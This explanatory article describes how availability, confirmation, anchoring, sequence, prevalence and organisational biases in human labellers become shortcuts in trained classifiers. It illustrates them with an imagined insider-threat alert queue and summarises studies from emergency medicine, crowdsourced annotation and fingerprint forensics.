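# How Labeller Bias Becomes a Shortcut in a Trained Model: Availability, Confirmation and Organisational Suspicion

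## What is a biased label, and how does it differ from a careless one?

A supervised classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples that people have already sorted. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, insurers to pick out doubtful claims, and social media companies to find abusive posts. Each training example consists of an input, which is the data about a case, and a label, which is the answer somebody attached to it. During training, the program predicts a label for each example, compares it with the attached one, and adjusts its internal settings to make later predictions more accurate by that measure. The finished program, usually called a model, then labels cases that nobody has looked at.

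An imaginary company uses monitoring software that raises an alert whenever an employee copies files to a memory stick, uploads them to a private account or emails them outside the company. A security analyst opens each alert and records a disposition, the decision to dismiss or escalate it. One department has a bad reputation among the analysts. The company trains a model on years of the analysts' dispositions so that the alerts most likely to matter come to the top of the queue.

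The company wants to know whether a person took data they had no right to take, which is the true target, but its files record what an analyst decided at the time. The two usually agree. When an analyst has escalated a harmless transfer, though, training treats "escalate" as the correct answer and pushes the model towards making the same mistake.

Testing does not necessarily reveal this. Developers normally keep some labelled examples out of training and score the model on them afterwards, which is called a held-out test. But the same analysts labelled those examples too. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a dissertation on how people label data, gives the example of annotators who see construction vehicles in a satellite image and wrongly mark the land as industrial. If that error occurs throughout both the training data and the test data, the score cannot reveal it, because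 a high score shows only that the model's outputs match the labels.

### Errors that cancel and errors that lean

Label noise consists of labelling errors that fall at random and tend to cancel out over many examples. Label bias consists of errors that lean in one direction for some people or cases, so they do not cancel out. A labeller can read every line, take plenty of time and still produce biased labels. In *Blind Spots and Biases*, a review of research on annotators' cognitive biases, Gautam and Srinath (2024) are more concerned about informed, well-intentioned annotators whose labels consistently diverge than about bored or distracted ones.

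Suppose nine people each label the same 1,000 comments on a football forum as abusive or harmless, and the majority's choice becomes the final label. All the comments are in fact harmless.

If nine careless labellers each mislabel 20% of 1,000 comments at random, the majority vote is wrong only when at least five of them mislabel the same comment. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so the chance that exactly five are wrong about a comment is 126 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 1.7%. The chance that six or more are wrong adds another 0.3%. The vote therefore mislabels about 20 comments, compared with about 200 for each labeller.

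Suppose the nine labellers are instead attentive supporters of one club. Of the 1,000 comments, 200 come from supporters of its rival, and all nine labellers wrongly mark every one of those as abusive. Each labeller's error rate is still 20%, but they all make the same errors, so the vote also gets those 200 comments wrong. Every error falls on the rival's supporters, and a check for disagreement among the labellers would find none.

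Real biases are seldom this complete. The table shows the results of a vote among nine labellers when each misreads only some of the rival supporters' comments and their errors are otherwise independent.

| How often one labeller misreads a harmless comment | How often the majority of nine misreads it |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |

If labellers misread 20% of ordinary comments and 40% of those from rival supporters, a majority vote lowers both error rates but widens the gap between them from 20 percentage points to about 25. If labellers misread 60% of the rival supporters' comments, the vote produces the wrong label for those comments more often than a single labeller would.

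Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, proved the general result. With enough competent labellers, the error of a majority vote shrinks exponentially as the crowd grows, and any gap between groups approaches the gap in the true answers. But in a small crowd whose members lean the same way, they describe the vote as "a bias accumulator rather than a filter". In the football case, the dividing line is an error rate of 50%. A much larger crowd would eventually correct the vote on comments that each labeller misreads 40% of the time, but adding labellers makes the vote worse on those that each misreads 60% of the time. People who share a grudge probably also misread the same comments, so a vote would correct fewer errors than the table shows. Majority voting remains the common way to combine labels,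 and Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, worked out conditions under which no other method would do better, including a limit on how much noise the labels contain.

In many organisations only one person labels each case, so there is no vote. Random slips can still partly cancel during training, because the model learns from many similar cases at once. But *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that even random labelling errors distort a classifier's predictions, and that collecting more data does not remove the distortion. If 10% of a certain kind of comment are really abusive and labellers flip one label in five at random, 26% of those comments will be labelled "abusive". For a kind of comment that is abusive half the time, the figure stays at 50%. Uniform noise like this pulls estimates towards the middle but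 keeps them in the same order, which is often good enough for deciding what to look at first, whereas label bias can change the order.

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a measurement of the true answer plus error, and attribute the error to the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable leaning, and passing slips from tiredness or distraction. They applied this scheme to 500 pairs of sentences, for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. Items differed most, and the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous ones. Stable differences between annotators remained, and the study concluded that the errors were structured rather than purely random. This probably understates the problem, because the main analysis counted a label as an error when it departed from the annotators' consensus,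 and so would have missed any leaning that all four shared.

### Shortcuts and identity-linked signals

Structure in labelling errors matters because a model can learn it. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that human labelling errors correlate with the text being labelled, so models may learn the errors too. Robustness to random noise did not carry over to these human errors. On the football forum, a model could learn the labellers' bias from a club badge beside each username. If it connects the rival's badge with "abusive", it will match the partisan labellers very well without learning anything about abuse.

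A signal of this kind is called a shortcut if a model relies on it because it predicts the labels, even though it is not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) collects many examples. Some image classifiers recognised cows only when they stood on grass. Another model detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and used the hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

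*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that researchers have not settled on one formal definition of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) describes it as reliance on a part of the input that helps prediction only during training. This definition fits the X-ray case, but it fits biased labels less well. After training has ended, the rival's badge will still predict what partisan labellers would decide, even though it never predicted whether a comment is abusive. A definition that compares the model's output with the true target covers both cases, while one that compares it with more labels from the same people would miss the badge.

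The badge is also an identity-linked signal, meaning an input that reveals who a person is or which group they belong to. Some of these signals are direct, such as a name or a department. Others are indirect, such as dialect or login hours, and can serve as proxies for a direct signal when it is absent. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes that language models often rely wrongly on pronouns and proper nouns, and links this to bias in hiring and loan decisions. In the company's alerts, the department field is an obvious candidate for the same kind of wrong reliance.

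### Four ways a judgement comes to lean

Availability bias means judging something more likely because examples of it come easily to mind, as recent ones often do. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman introduced the idea in *Availability* (1973). They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, because words starting with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K third. This habit is generally reasonable, because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples memorable.

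Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, stresses that it is usually unwitting, unlike a lawyer's deliberate building of a case, and that it affects even people with no stake in the answer. An analyst who suspects that files were stolen may search for signs of theft and never check whether a manager had asked for the files.

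Anchoring bias means adjusting too little from the first piece of information received. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin before estimating what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. In an alert queue, the severity score at the top of the screen could anchor a labeller's judgement in the same way.

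Organisational bias is a shared suspicion of, or trust in, particular people or departments. It affects whom an organisation examines and how it judges them. It can appear in watch lists, office stories and the advice new analysts get in their first week. Because colleagues share the bias, asking a second colleague is a poor check on it.

### Where labels come from

Developers get labels from three main sources, and the likely biases differ from one to the next.

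Paid annotators often work through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, which split a large labelling job into small tasks. They are quick and relatively cheap, so a developer can afford several labels per item and use a vote to remove much of the noise. There may be a lot of it, since Beck lists poor working conditions, weak commitment and automated bots among the threats to quality. The design of the task can also add bias. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of workers who decide which products are relevant to the search "paella pan". They may favour Spanish products because Spain brings paella to mind, which is availability bias. Confirmation bias could lead a worker with a mistaken idea of the pan to look only for features that fit it. After a run of products that have nothing to do with kitchens,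 an ordinary saucepan may look close enough because of anchoring. Organisational bias is less likely on a platform, where workers have no history with the people they judge, but the instructions can still introduce it. Gautam and Srinath warn that instructions can prime annotators for or against particular material.

A second source of labels is specialists' everyday decisions, which include the company's dispositions. These labels cost almost nothing extra and come from people who know the work. But the analyst was trying to clear a queue, not teach a model, and a quick dismissal may only mean that the shift was ending. Often one person decides alone, so there is no vote to average out even careless mistakes. All four biases can affect the decision, because the analyst remembers last week's leak, sees the severity score first, may look mainly for what fits a hunch, and has heard talk about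 the department. Beck cautions that developers who assume expert labels are always correct risk overlooking bias in them.

Labels taken from the outcomes of investigations can still be biased, although they look like the safest kind because somebody gathered evidence before reaching a verdict. Fact-checking is a well-documented case. According to *Cognitive Biases in Fact-Checking and Their Countermeasures* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2024), a reporter at the American organisation PolitiFact proposes a rating for a politician's statement, works through it with an editor, and passes it to two more editors before a majority vote settles it. Researchers use human verdicts on truthfulness to train automatic fact-checkers. The care taken over these verdicts should reduce noise, but they still depend on human judgement, and the paper identifies 39 cognitive biases that could affect fact-checking.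 Soprano and colleagues chose these by reasoning through definitions and scenarios, so the number does not measure how often any of them occurs.

Confirmation bias is a particular risk in investigations because they often begin with a suspicion. Organisational bias can enter earlier, when someone decides whom to investigate. People who were never investigated have no recorded outcome, so a department under constant scrutiny will have more confirmed offences on record than an equally honest one that nobody scrutinises.

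## How do recent and familiar cases change what labellers mark?

The cases an analyst has already seen can change how they label the next alert, even if they suspect nobody in particular. Suppose an analyst handles a serious theft in which an employee took customer records on a memory stick. Availability bias makes memory sticks look more dangerous to that analyst for the next week or so, and the analyst escalates some ordinary transfers as a result. In a sequence effect, the label an analyst has just given makes the next one more likely to match it or more likely to differ, even when no case was memorable. In the prevalence effect, analysts who rarely see real thefts get used to dismissing alerts and miss more of the thefts that do occur.

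Researchers do not always distinguish these effects. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), for instance, uses "anchoring" and "priming" as other names for the influence of whatever a person saw earlier. The distinction matters in practice because each effect leaves a different trace.

| Effect | Trace in the labels | What it takes to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | For some days after a memorable case, one labeller marks more cases of that kind as positive | Dates, and a record of who labelled what |
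| Sequence | A label depends on the one before it, even among cases with the same true answer | The order in which each labeller worked |
| Prevalence | Labellers miss many of the rare positives and raise few false alarms | Some cases with known answers |

A company that keeps only final dispositions, without times or analysts' names, cannot detect availability or sequence effects. The effects can also offset each other, because a recent theft makes analysts escalate more while the general rarity of theft makes them escalate less. A normal-looking escalation rate is therefore poor evidence that neither is influencing analysts.

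### Doctors after a memorable diagnosis

Emergency departments are useful for studying availability bias because their records show when a doctor saw a striking case and what the doctor did next. Ly (2021), in *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department*, studied 416,720 visits by patients short of breath to 7,370 doctors at 104 US hospitals for military veterans between 2011 and 2018. Breathlessness can be a sign of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, which doctors look for with a blood test or a CT scan. They ordered at least one of these tests on 9.0% of visits. In the ten days after a doctor had diagnosed an embolism, that doctor's testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3).

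Ly compared each doctor with the same doctor at other times, and adjusted for risk factors such as recent surgery or a fast pulse. Embolism testing did not detectably change after a doctor diagnosed a collapsed lung, and doctors who had just diagnosed an embolism did not order noticeably more thyroid tests or hand X-rays. So diagnosing an embolism seems to have made doctors think of embolisms, rather than made them more cautious in general. Ly found no statistically significant rise in embolism testing after the tenth day, although the later estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size.

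The doctors may not have been making mistakes. Ly could not tell whether they tested too much after an embolism or too little before it. The study also counted tests ordered, and ordering a test is more like deciding whom to investigate than assigning a final label. But extra attention can affect labels too. An analyst who looks harder at memory sticks for ten days will probably find more thefts that involve them, just as a closely watched department ends up with more offences on record.

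Experiments with written cases can show whether a recent case leads to wrong answers, because the experimenters know the correct diagnosis. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, tested 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) in Rotterdam, half in their first year and half in their second. The residents first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases, then diagnosed eight new cases without analysing them at length. Four of the new cases resembled earlier ones but had a different correct diagnosis.

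The second-year residents averaged 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alike cases and 2.19 on the others. They also gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often when they had recently seen it. First-year residents showed the reverse pattern, averaging 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others. Possibly a diagnosis comes to mind easily only for someone who already knows the disease fairly well, but with such a small sample, the reversal could also be partly luck.

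The residents then reanalysed the four look-alikes in a structured way. After this reflection, the second-years' score rose to 2.03 and the first-years' to 2.31. Since the first-years improved even though they had shown no availability bias, reflection may simply improve diagnosis in general, and some of the gain may come from having a second attempt.

Later experiments have given mixed results. *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* (Staal, Alsma and colleagues, 2021), which Mamede co-authored, used the same method on 117 residents in the Netherlands and the United States and found no significant availability effect. The residents also reached correct diagnoses faster than incorrect ones, in 115 seconds against 129. This counts against simply telling labellers to slow down, but it does not prove that speed is harmless, because easy cases are probably both quicker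 to diagnose and less prone to error.

Knowledge may be better protection. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals practised telling apart diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. A week later the experimenters exposed them to one disease and then tested them on others that resembled it. According to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website, residents who had not practised the relevant group of diseases were twice as likely to give the recently seen, incorrect diagnosis.

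Availability errors may also be rare because the sequences of cases that allow them are rare. *Automated detection of heuristics and biases among pathologists in a computer-based system* looked for diagnostic errors that fitted the definitions of several biases. Where the order of cases allowed availability bias to operate, 32.7% of errors fitted it, compared with 10.7% for anchoring. But such sequences were so scarce that the average participant made only about one availability error, compared with more than two anchoring errors. An error that fits the definition of a bias can also have some other cause.

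In all these studies, the doctors remembered a disease. Monday's theft could likewise make the analyst wary of memory sticks. It could also make the analyst wary of the thief's colleagues, which would be more dangerous in training data because it would connect the label to an identity-linked signal such as the department field. That is a reasonable guess, but none of the medical studies tested whether a recent incident involving one person or team biases later labels about them. The studies of sequence and prevalence effects didn't test this either, since their labellers judged texts and medical images rather than the conduct of people they knew.

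### What models did with annotators' mental short cuts

Availability can also affect examples that people write from scratch. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to read short Wikipedia passages and write difficult, four-option multiple-choice questions about them. The workers wrote 1,225 questions.

Malaviya and colleagues could not observe what came to a worker's mind, so they looked for likely effects. A worker who has just thought of a question already has the correct answer in mind and may enter it as the first option. The beginning and end of a passage are easier to recall than the middle, so a worker relying on memory may take answers from the first or last sentence. The researchers also measured signs of other shortcuts, such as spending little time or copying phrases from the passage. Several of these measures correlated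 moderately with workers' scores on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer, which suggests that the measures partly reflect how people think.

Questions from workers who relied heavily on shortcuts were easier for models that also used shortcuts. One such model answered 42% of all the questions correctly without the passage, compared with 25% for guessing. Another, given only the passage's first and last sentences, answered 56% correctly.

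The researchers then trained models on questions from the third of workers who scored highest on a given measure, and tested them on everyone else's questions. Training on workers who favoured the first and last sentences gave 84.8% accuracy, compared with 88.1% after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen workers. For workers who put the correct answer first, the difference was 0.6 points, well within the variation between runs. Earlier research had found that models perform poorly on examples from annotators absent from their training data, and this result suggests that the choice of annotators can make the problem worse.

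Availability is only one possible explanation. Workers who took short cuts also wrote more questions that the passage could not answer, so models trained on their questions may have done worse because the questions were generally poor. Availability here referred to which part of a passage was easiest to remember, which differs from an analyst's memory of last week's theft. Either could still give a model a pattern that has little to do with the task.

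### How one label affects the next

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for sequence effects in labels that paid workers had produced for other projects. They used a regression, a method for estimating how strongly each of several factors predicts an outcome:

current label = β₀ + β₁ × previous label + β₂ × expert's label + random error

If workers judge every item on its merits, the previous label should not help predict the current one once the equation includes the expert's label, so β₁ should be zero. A positive β₁ means each label moves towards the one before it, and a negative β₁ means workers tend to switch.

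Mathur and colleagues found both effects. In one task, workers read about two events and decided which had happened first. Among workers who were right at least 60% of the time, β₁ was −0.567. The equation predicts log-odds for yes/no labels (explained below), so giving an answer cut the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 43%. Some workers may have felt that a run of identical answers had gone on too long, which is the gambler's fallacy. When workers rated translations on a 100-point scale, their scores moved slightly towards the previous score. This pull was about six times stronger among workers who had failed quality checks. Among the better workers, it weakened as they got further into a batch of 100.

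Averaging did little to remove the effect from the translation scores, because every worker saw the items in the same order. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a bad translation than after a good one, and averaging fifteen workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.12. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the sequence effects fall on different items and tend to cancel. This turns label bias into label noise, but it works only if several people label each item, which rules it out for most alert queues.

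Recent cases also influence specialists' judgments. Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021), in *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, showed trained radiologists artificial lesions on sections of real mammograms and asked them to reproduce each shape. On average, the shapes they reported were shifted 13% of the way towards the previous lesion. Untrained students showed a similar bias.

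Ren, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Serial Dependence in Dermatological Judgments*, found the same tendency outside the laboratory. They analysed about 756,000 judgements that 1,137 people, mostly medical students, made on a phone app about whether skin marks were cancerous. When an image moderately resembled the previous one, the error rate rose by up to 4.1%, against an overall rate of 18.6%. An image's influence had mostly faded four images later, much sooner than the ten days in Ly's study, which is a good reason to treat the two effects separately.

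Labels can also drift over a whole session. Beck and colleagues had 908 people label tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". Fatigue or boredom may be the cause, but everyone who worked on a batch saw it in the same order, so the study could not separate these effects from the influence of particular tweets. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator saw the texts in a separate random order, but one still noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts.

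### Why people miss what they rarely see

The prevalence effect is probably the most serious of the three for systems that look for fraud or theft, because real cases of either are rare. Earlier researchers documented the effect in radiology and airport baggage screening. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) traced it from individual workers through crowd labels to trained models.

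They began with data from an earlier experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous ones, called blasts, and others. When only 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Combining seven students' answers by majority vote raised the miss rate, because the average student missed more than 50%, the dividing line in the football example. The students missed so many because they had seen very few blasts, not because they held a grudge. When 25% of the cells were blasts, voting reduced misses, as it usually does.

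Adding an AI labeller to the vote may not help much. *JABER* (2026), which proposes a quality-control method for labels from both people and AI systems, warns that people and AI can share biases, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right.

#### The field experiment

Epping and colleagues then ran an experiment with 290 workers on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. One third of the images had known answers, and workers learned after each of these whether they had been right. Workers got no feedback on the remaining images, which were the ones to be labelled, and 20% of these were always blasts.

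The researchers varied the share of blasts in the feedback images (20% or 50%) and the way workers answered (yes or no, or a probability on a slider). This made four groups of about 70 people each. In the groups with 20% blasts in the feedback, individual workers missed around 35–40% of the blasts and wrongly marked roughly 10–15% of the other cells as blasts.

Balanced feedback reduced misses, even though blasts were no more common among the images that needed labels, but it also raised false alarms. A company could similarly train analysts on practice alerts, half of which are real thefts. The analysts would catch more thieves, but each additional false alarm would put an innocent employee under investigation, so this approach is less attractive than it is for blood cells. Epping and colleagues advise keeping a separate set of test cases with a realistic share of positives to measure how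 labellers perform on ordinary work.

Individual workers still missed about as many blasts when asked for probabilities. But when the feedback contained 20% blasts, the average of nine workers' probabilities missed far fewer than nine yes/no answers did. Yes/no answers lose the difference between a worker who puts the chance of a blast at 45% and one who puts it at 5%, because both would answer "no".

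#### Recalibration in log-odds

The researchers also corrected the probabilities after collecting them. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The correction turns a stated probability p into a new one, f(p):

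ln[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

The number β moves every estimate up or down, while α spreads the estimates apart or draws them together. Epping and colleagues chose the values that best fitted the images with known answers, then applied them to the rest. For example, with invented values of 2 for both α and β, an estimate of 40% becomes 77%, but an estimate of 10% becomes 8%. A correction like this can catch doubtful positives without flagging clear negatives.

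When only 20% of the feedback images were blasts, correcting each worker separately raised individual misses to about 60%. A worker who cannot easily tell the cells apart and knows that most are harmless should rarely be more than 50% sure of a blast, so a more accurate probability will often still mean answering "no". Averaging these cautious estimates produces another cautious estimate, even though nine people leaning the same way are stronger evidence than one. Of the images that the crowd gave a roughly 29–43% chance of being a blast, about three quarters were blasts.

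Recalibrating the crowd's average too corrected this. Misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%, and larger crowds now improved the result. But the method needs some correct answers to fit. If a company used its investigators' past verdicts as those answers, recalibration would move the analysts' labels toward any bias in those verdicts.

#### The networks trained on the labels

Finally, Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each version of the labels and compared their outputs with the true answers on images not used in training. The networks largely reproduced the pattern of errors in their labels. In the groups whose feedback contained 20% blasts, the networks trained on the recalibrated crowd labels missed the fewest blasts.

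Networks trained on the yes/no labels from those groups missed 24% of blasts, compared with 28% for the labels. Epping and colleagues suggest that models "may not fully inherit the biases" in their labels, but they did not test why. A likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out during training. If nine workers happened to miss one blast but other workers caught several similar ones, the network would tend to call all of them blasts. If workers consistently missed a certain kind of blast, the network would miss it too. The networks' probabilities were also less reliable than those in the labels.

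The experiment covered one task on one platform, and two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs the platform. Still, the researchers changed only the feedback and the form of the answer, and both changes affected the networks trained on the labels. The prevalence effect makes labellers miss positives of every kind, so it would not by itself single out any department. It could do so if analysts expected theft to be rarer in some departments and dismissed alerts from those departments more readily, but the experiment could not test this because it had no groups to compare.

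## How does a first impression turn into a confirmed label?

Earlier cases influence an analyst's label, and so does the order in which the analyst sees the facts of the current case.

Suppose someone in the distrusted department copies 300 files to a memory stick at 7.40 in the evening, and an alert about it reaches the company's queue with a severity score of 8 out of 10. The analyst sees the score and the department's name before any other details, and already suspects theft.

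The analyst then looks for evidence that fits a theft, such as other late transfers or a recent resignation, and misses the email in which a manager asked for the files. *Justice at Risk* (2025), a study of how information about reoffending risk affects judgements of guilt, describes the same habit in police work. Once officers have a suspect, they tend to search only for more incriminating evidence about that person.

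Some of the evidence will be ambiguous, such as files from a folder named "backup", which could mean a routine copy or a thin cover story. An analyst who already suspects theft will probably see a cover story. Similarly, the FBI agents who wrongly believed that the CIA officer Brian Kelley was a Russian spy saw the lack of evidence against him as a sign of skill. *Justice at Risk* also cites research in which crime scene investigators interpreted a scene differently depending on whether someone had told them beforehand that it was a suicide or a violent death.

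After finding two or three details that fit the initial suspicion, the analyst feels sure enough to escalate the alert and move on to the next one. If the analyst had started from an innocent explanation, a calendar entry for a client visit might have ended the search just as quickly.

Every fact in the analyst's notes may be accurate, but the notes do not list the checks the analyst skipped, so a supervisor who reads them will see a well-supported decision. The training data contain only the alert and the label "escalate".

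### Anchoring, confirmation and copying

Anchoring can lead to the same label without any suspicion. An analyst who would normally rate this alert 3 out of 10 might rate it 5 after seeing the software's 8, despite reading all the evidence fairly. Confirmation bias affects which records the analyst opens and how the analyst interprets them. If the screen shows that a colleague has already escalated the alert, the analyst may copy that decision without weighing the evidence, out of trust or to save time.

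Analysts under these different influences would probably respond differently to the manager's email. An anchored analyst would lower the rating, but not by enough. An analyst with confirmation bias might explain the email away by supposing the manager was involved. An analyst who had only copied a colleague's label would have no theory to defend, and might change the label as soon as the colleague did. In practice the influences mix, and experiments often cannot separate them.

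### Judging a document before reading it

In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) induced several biases in paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and traced the effects through to trained models. The workers marked whether each document was relevant to a given topic. The documents were web pages, news articles and medical papers that already had expert labels from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). With an ordinary screen layout, individual workers matched the experts about 80% of the time.

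To induce anchoring, Eickhoff first showed workers only the topic, the document's age and length, and a random number with the meaningless name "k-Index". Workers had to guess a label from these details, and 49% of their answers were correct. They could change their answers after seeing the document, but accuracy rose only to 67%, compared with 81% among workers who saw everything at once. Workers who judged the document first and saw the details afterwards did as well as those who saw everything at once, so the details lowered accuracy only when they came first.

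Workers would reach 67% accuracy if they kept their original guess for about 44% of documents and judged the rest as well as the comparison group did. Eickhoff attributes the result to anchoring, but confirmation bias could also explain it, since a worker who had guessed "relevant" may have read the document looking for links to the topic. Workers were paid three US cents per label, so some may have just wanted to finish.

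Eickhoff studied copying by showing earlier workers' votes beside the answer buttons. Workers tended to follow invented votes whether or not they were correct, although near-even splits had little effect. Showing the real votes lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%, apparently because later workers followed early mistakes. Copied mistakes also make a majority vote less reliable.

Two other layouts also changed workers' judgements. Workers marked 59% of documents as relevant when the screen gave the age, length and k-Index, but only 44% when it listed them as "unknown". When workers ranked three documents, they put a particular irrelevant one first 35% of the time if the third document was similar to it but worse, and 12% of the time if the third document was unrelated.

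#### From biased labels to worse search results

Eickhoff then collected labels for 4,500 topic-document pairs. Three workers labelled each pair under each of five layouts, one for each of four biases and one neutral. The paper reports a total of 135,000 labels, although these numbers multiply to 67,500.

Labels from the neutral layout matched the experts' 79% of the time. Accuracy fell to 63% when workers guessed first, 69% when they saw earlier votes, 70% when details were missing and 71% when they ranked documents. For one set of medical topics, the guess-first labels were right only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Combining the four biased sets by majority vote gave 69% accuracy, so the biases did not cancel out.

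Eickhoff used each set of labels to train two programs that rank search results. One was LambdaMART, which combines many decision trees, and the other was a neural network. For comparison, the study included BM25, a formula that needs no training and scores documents by the search words they contain.

The table shows each ranker's nDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top. In its usual form, nDCG divides each document's relevance by log₂(position + 1), adds up the results, and divides the sum by the sum for a perfect ranking. A relevant document in third place therefore counts half as much as one in first place.

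| Ranker and training labels | Web pages | Medical papers | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMART, expert labels | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| LambdaMART, neutral layout | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| LambdaMART, earlier votes visible | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| LambdaMART, guess first | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Neural network, neutral layout | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Neural network, earlier votes visible | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
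| Neural network, guess first | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| BM25, no training | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The rankers trained on guess-first labels scored below the BM25 formula in five of six comparisons and tied with it in the sixth. A search company with only those labels would have done better ignoring them and using BM25. The damage is visible because Eickhoff scored the rankers against the experts' labels rather than the workers' own.

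Biased labels also made it harder to choose between existing search systems. Eickhoff ranked systems from past competitions by how well they performed on each set of labels, then compared each ranking with the one from NIST's labels. The correlation was between 0.74 and 0.93 for the neutral layout and between 0.53 and 0.72 for the guess-first layout, where 1 means an identical order.

Having to guess from useless details is a harsher test than glimpsing a severity score, which probably carries some real information. Software that makes analysts set a provisional priority before opening an alert would be closer to Eickhoff's design.

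### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

Specialists might resist first impressions better than crowd workers. Much of the evidence comes from fingerprint examiners, who compare an often smudged or incomplete print from a crime scene with a clear print from a suspect.

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Dror, Charlton and Péron used this well-known mistake to mislead five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience (*Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, 2006). The examiners had agreed to be tested within the next 12 months but did not know when. A colleague brought each of them a pair of prints, said it was the FBI's mistaken match, and asked them to ignore that and judge only the prints.

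In fact, each examiner had declared that same pair a match in a real case in 2000. Only one called it a match again. Three now said the prints did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Curley, Munro and colleagues object in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that the sample was tiny and the study had no control group. Examiners sometimes contradict themselves even without a misleading story. Kassin, Dror and Kukucka (2013) cite research in which examiners who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion about 10% of the time. But at that rate, the chance that at least four of five examiners would change their minds is about one in 2,000. Even if the rate for these prints were 30%, it would be only about 3%. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the story was so extreme that the study provides little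 evidence about the effect of everyday hints.

Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, tested milder hints. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Four pairs came with a misleading detail, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had a misleading detail and 2 of 24 when they had none, mostly on difficult prints. If the details had no effect, a split at least this lopsided would still occur by chance about a third of the time. The study is often cited as stronger evidence than this. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), for instance, reports the 17% of decisions that changed after a misleading detail but not the 8% that changed without one.

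#### The dispute over the studies

Many in the fingerprint profession rejected the idea that context could sway them. Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up* quotes a 2007 letter from Martin Leadbetter, chairman of the UK's Fingerprint Society, who wrote that an examiner influenced by gory stories was either incapable of the job or so immature that he or she "should seek employment at Disneyland".

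The same article describes a larger study by two British police researchers, Lisa Hall and Emma Player. They gave 70 examiners at London's Metropolitan Police the same partial print, and told half that the case was a forgery and half that it was a murder. Half of the murder group felt emotionally affected, compared with 6% of the forgery group, but the two groups reached very similar conclusions. Dror objected that a story can have its full influence only if people believe it is real. Hall and Player replied that the examiners had not known the aim of the study.

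Both results could be right, because the two sides were also testing different things. A murder may upset an examiner, but it does not suggest whether the prints match, whereas the Madrid story strongly suggested the answer.

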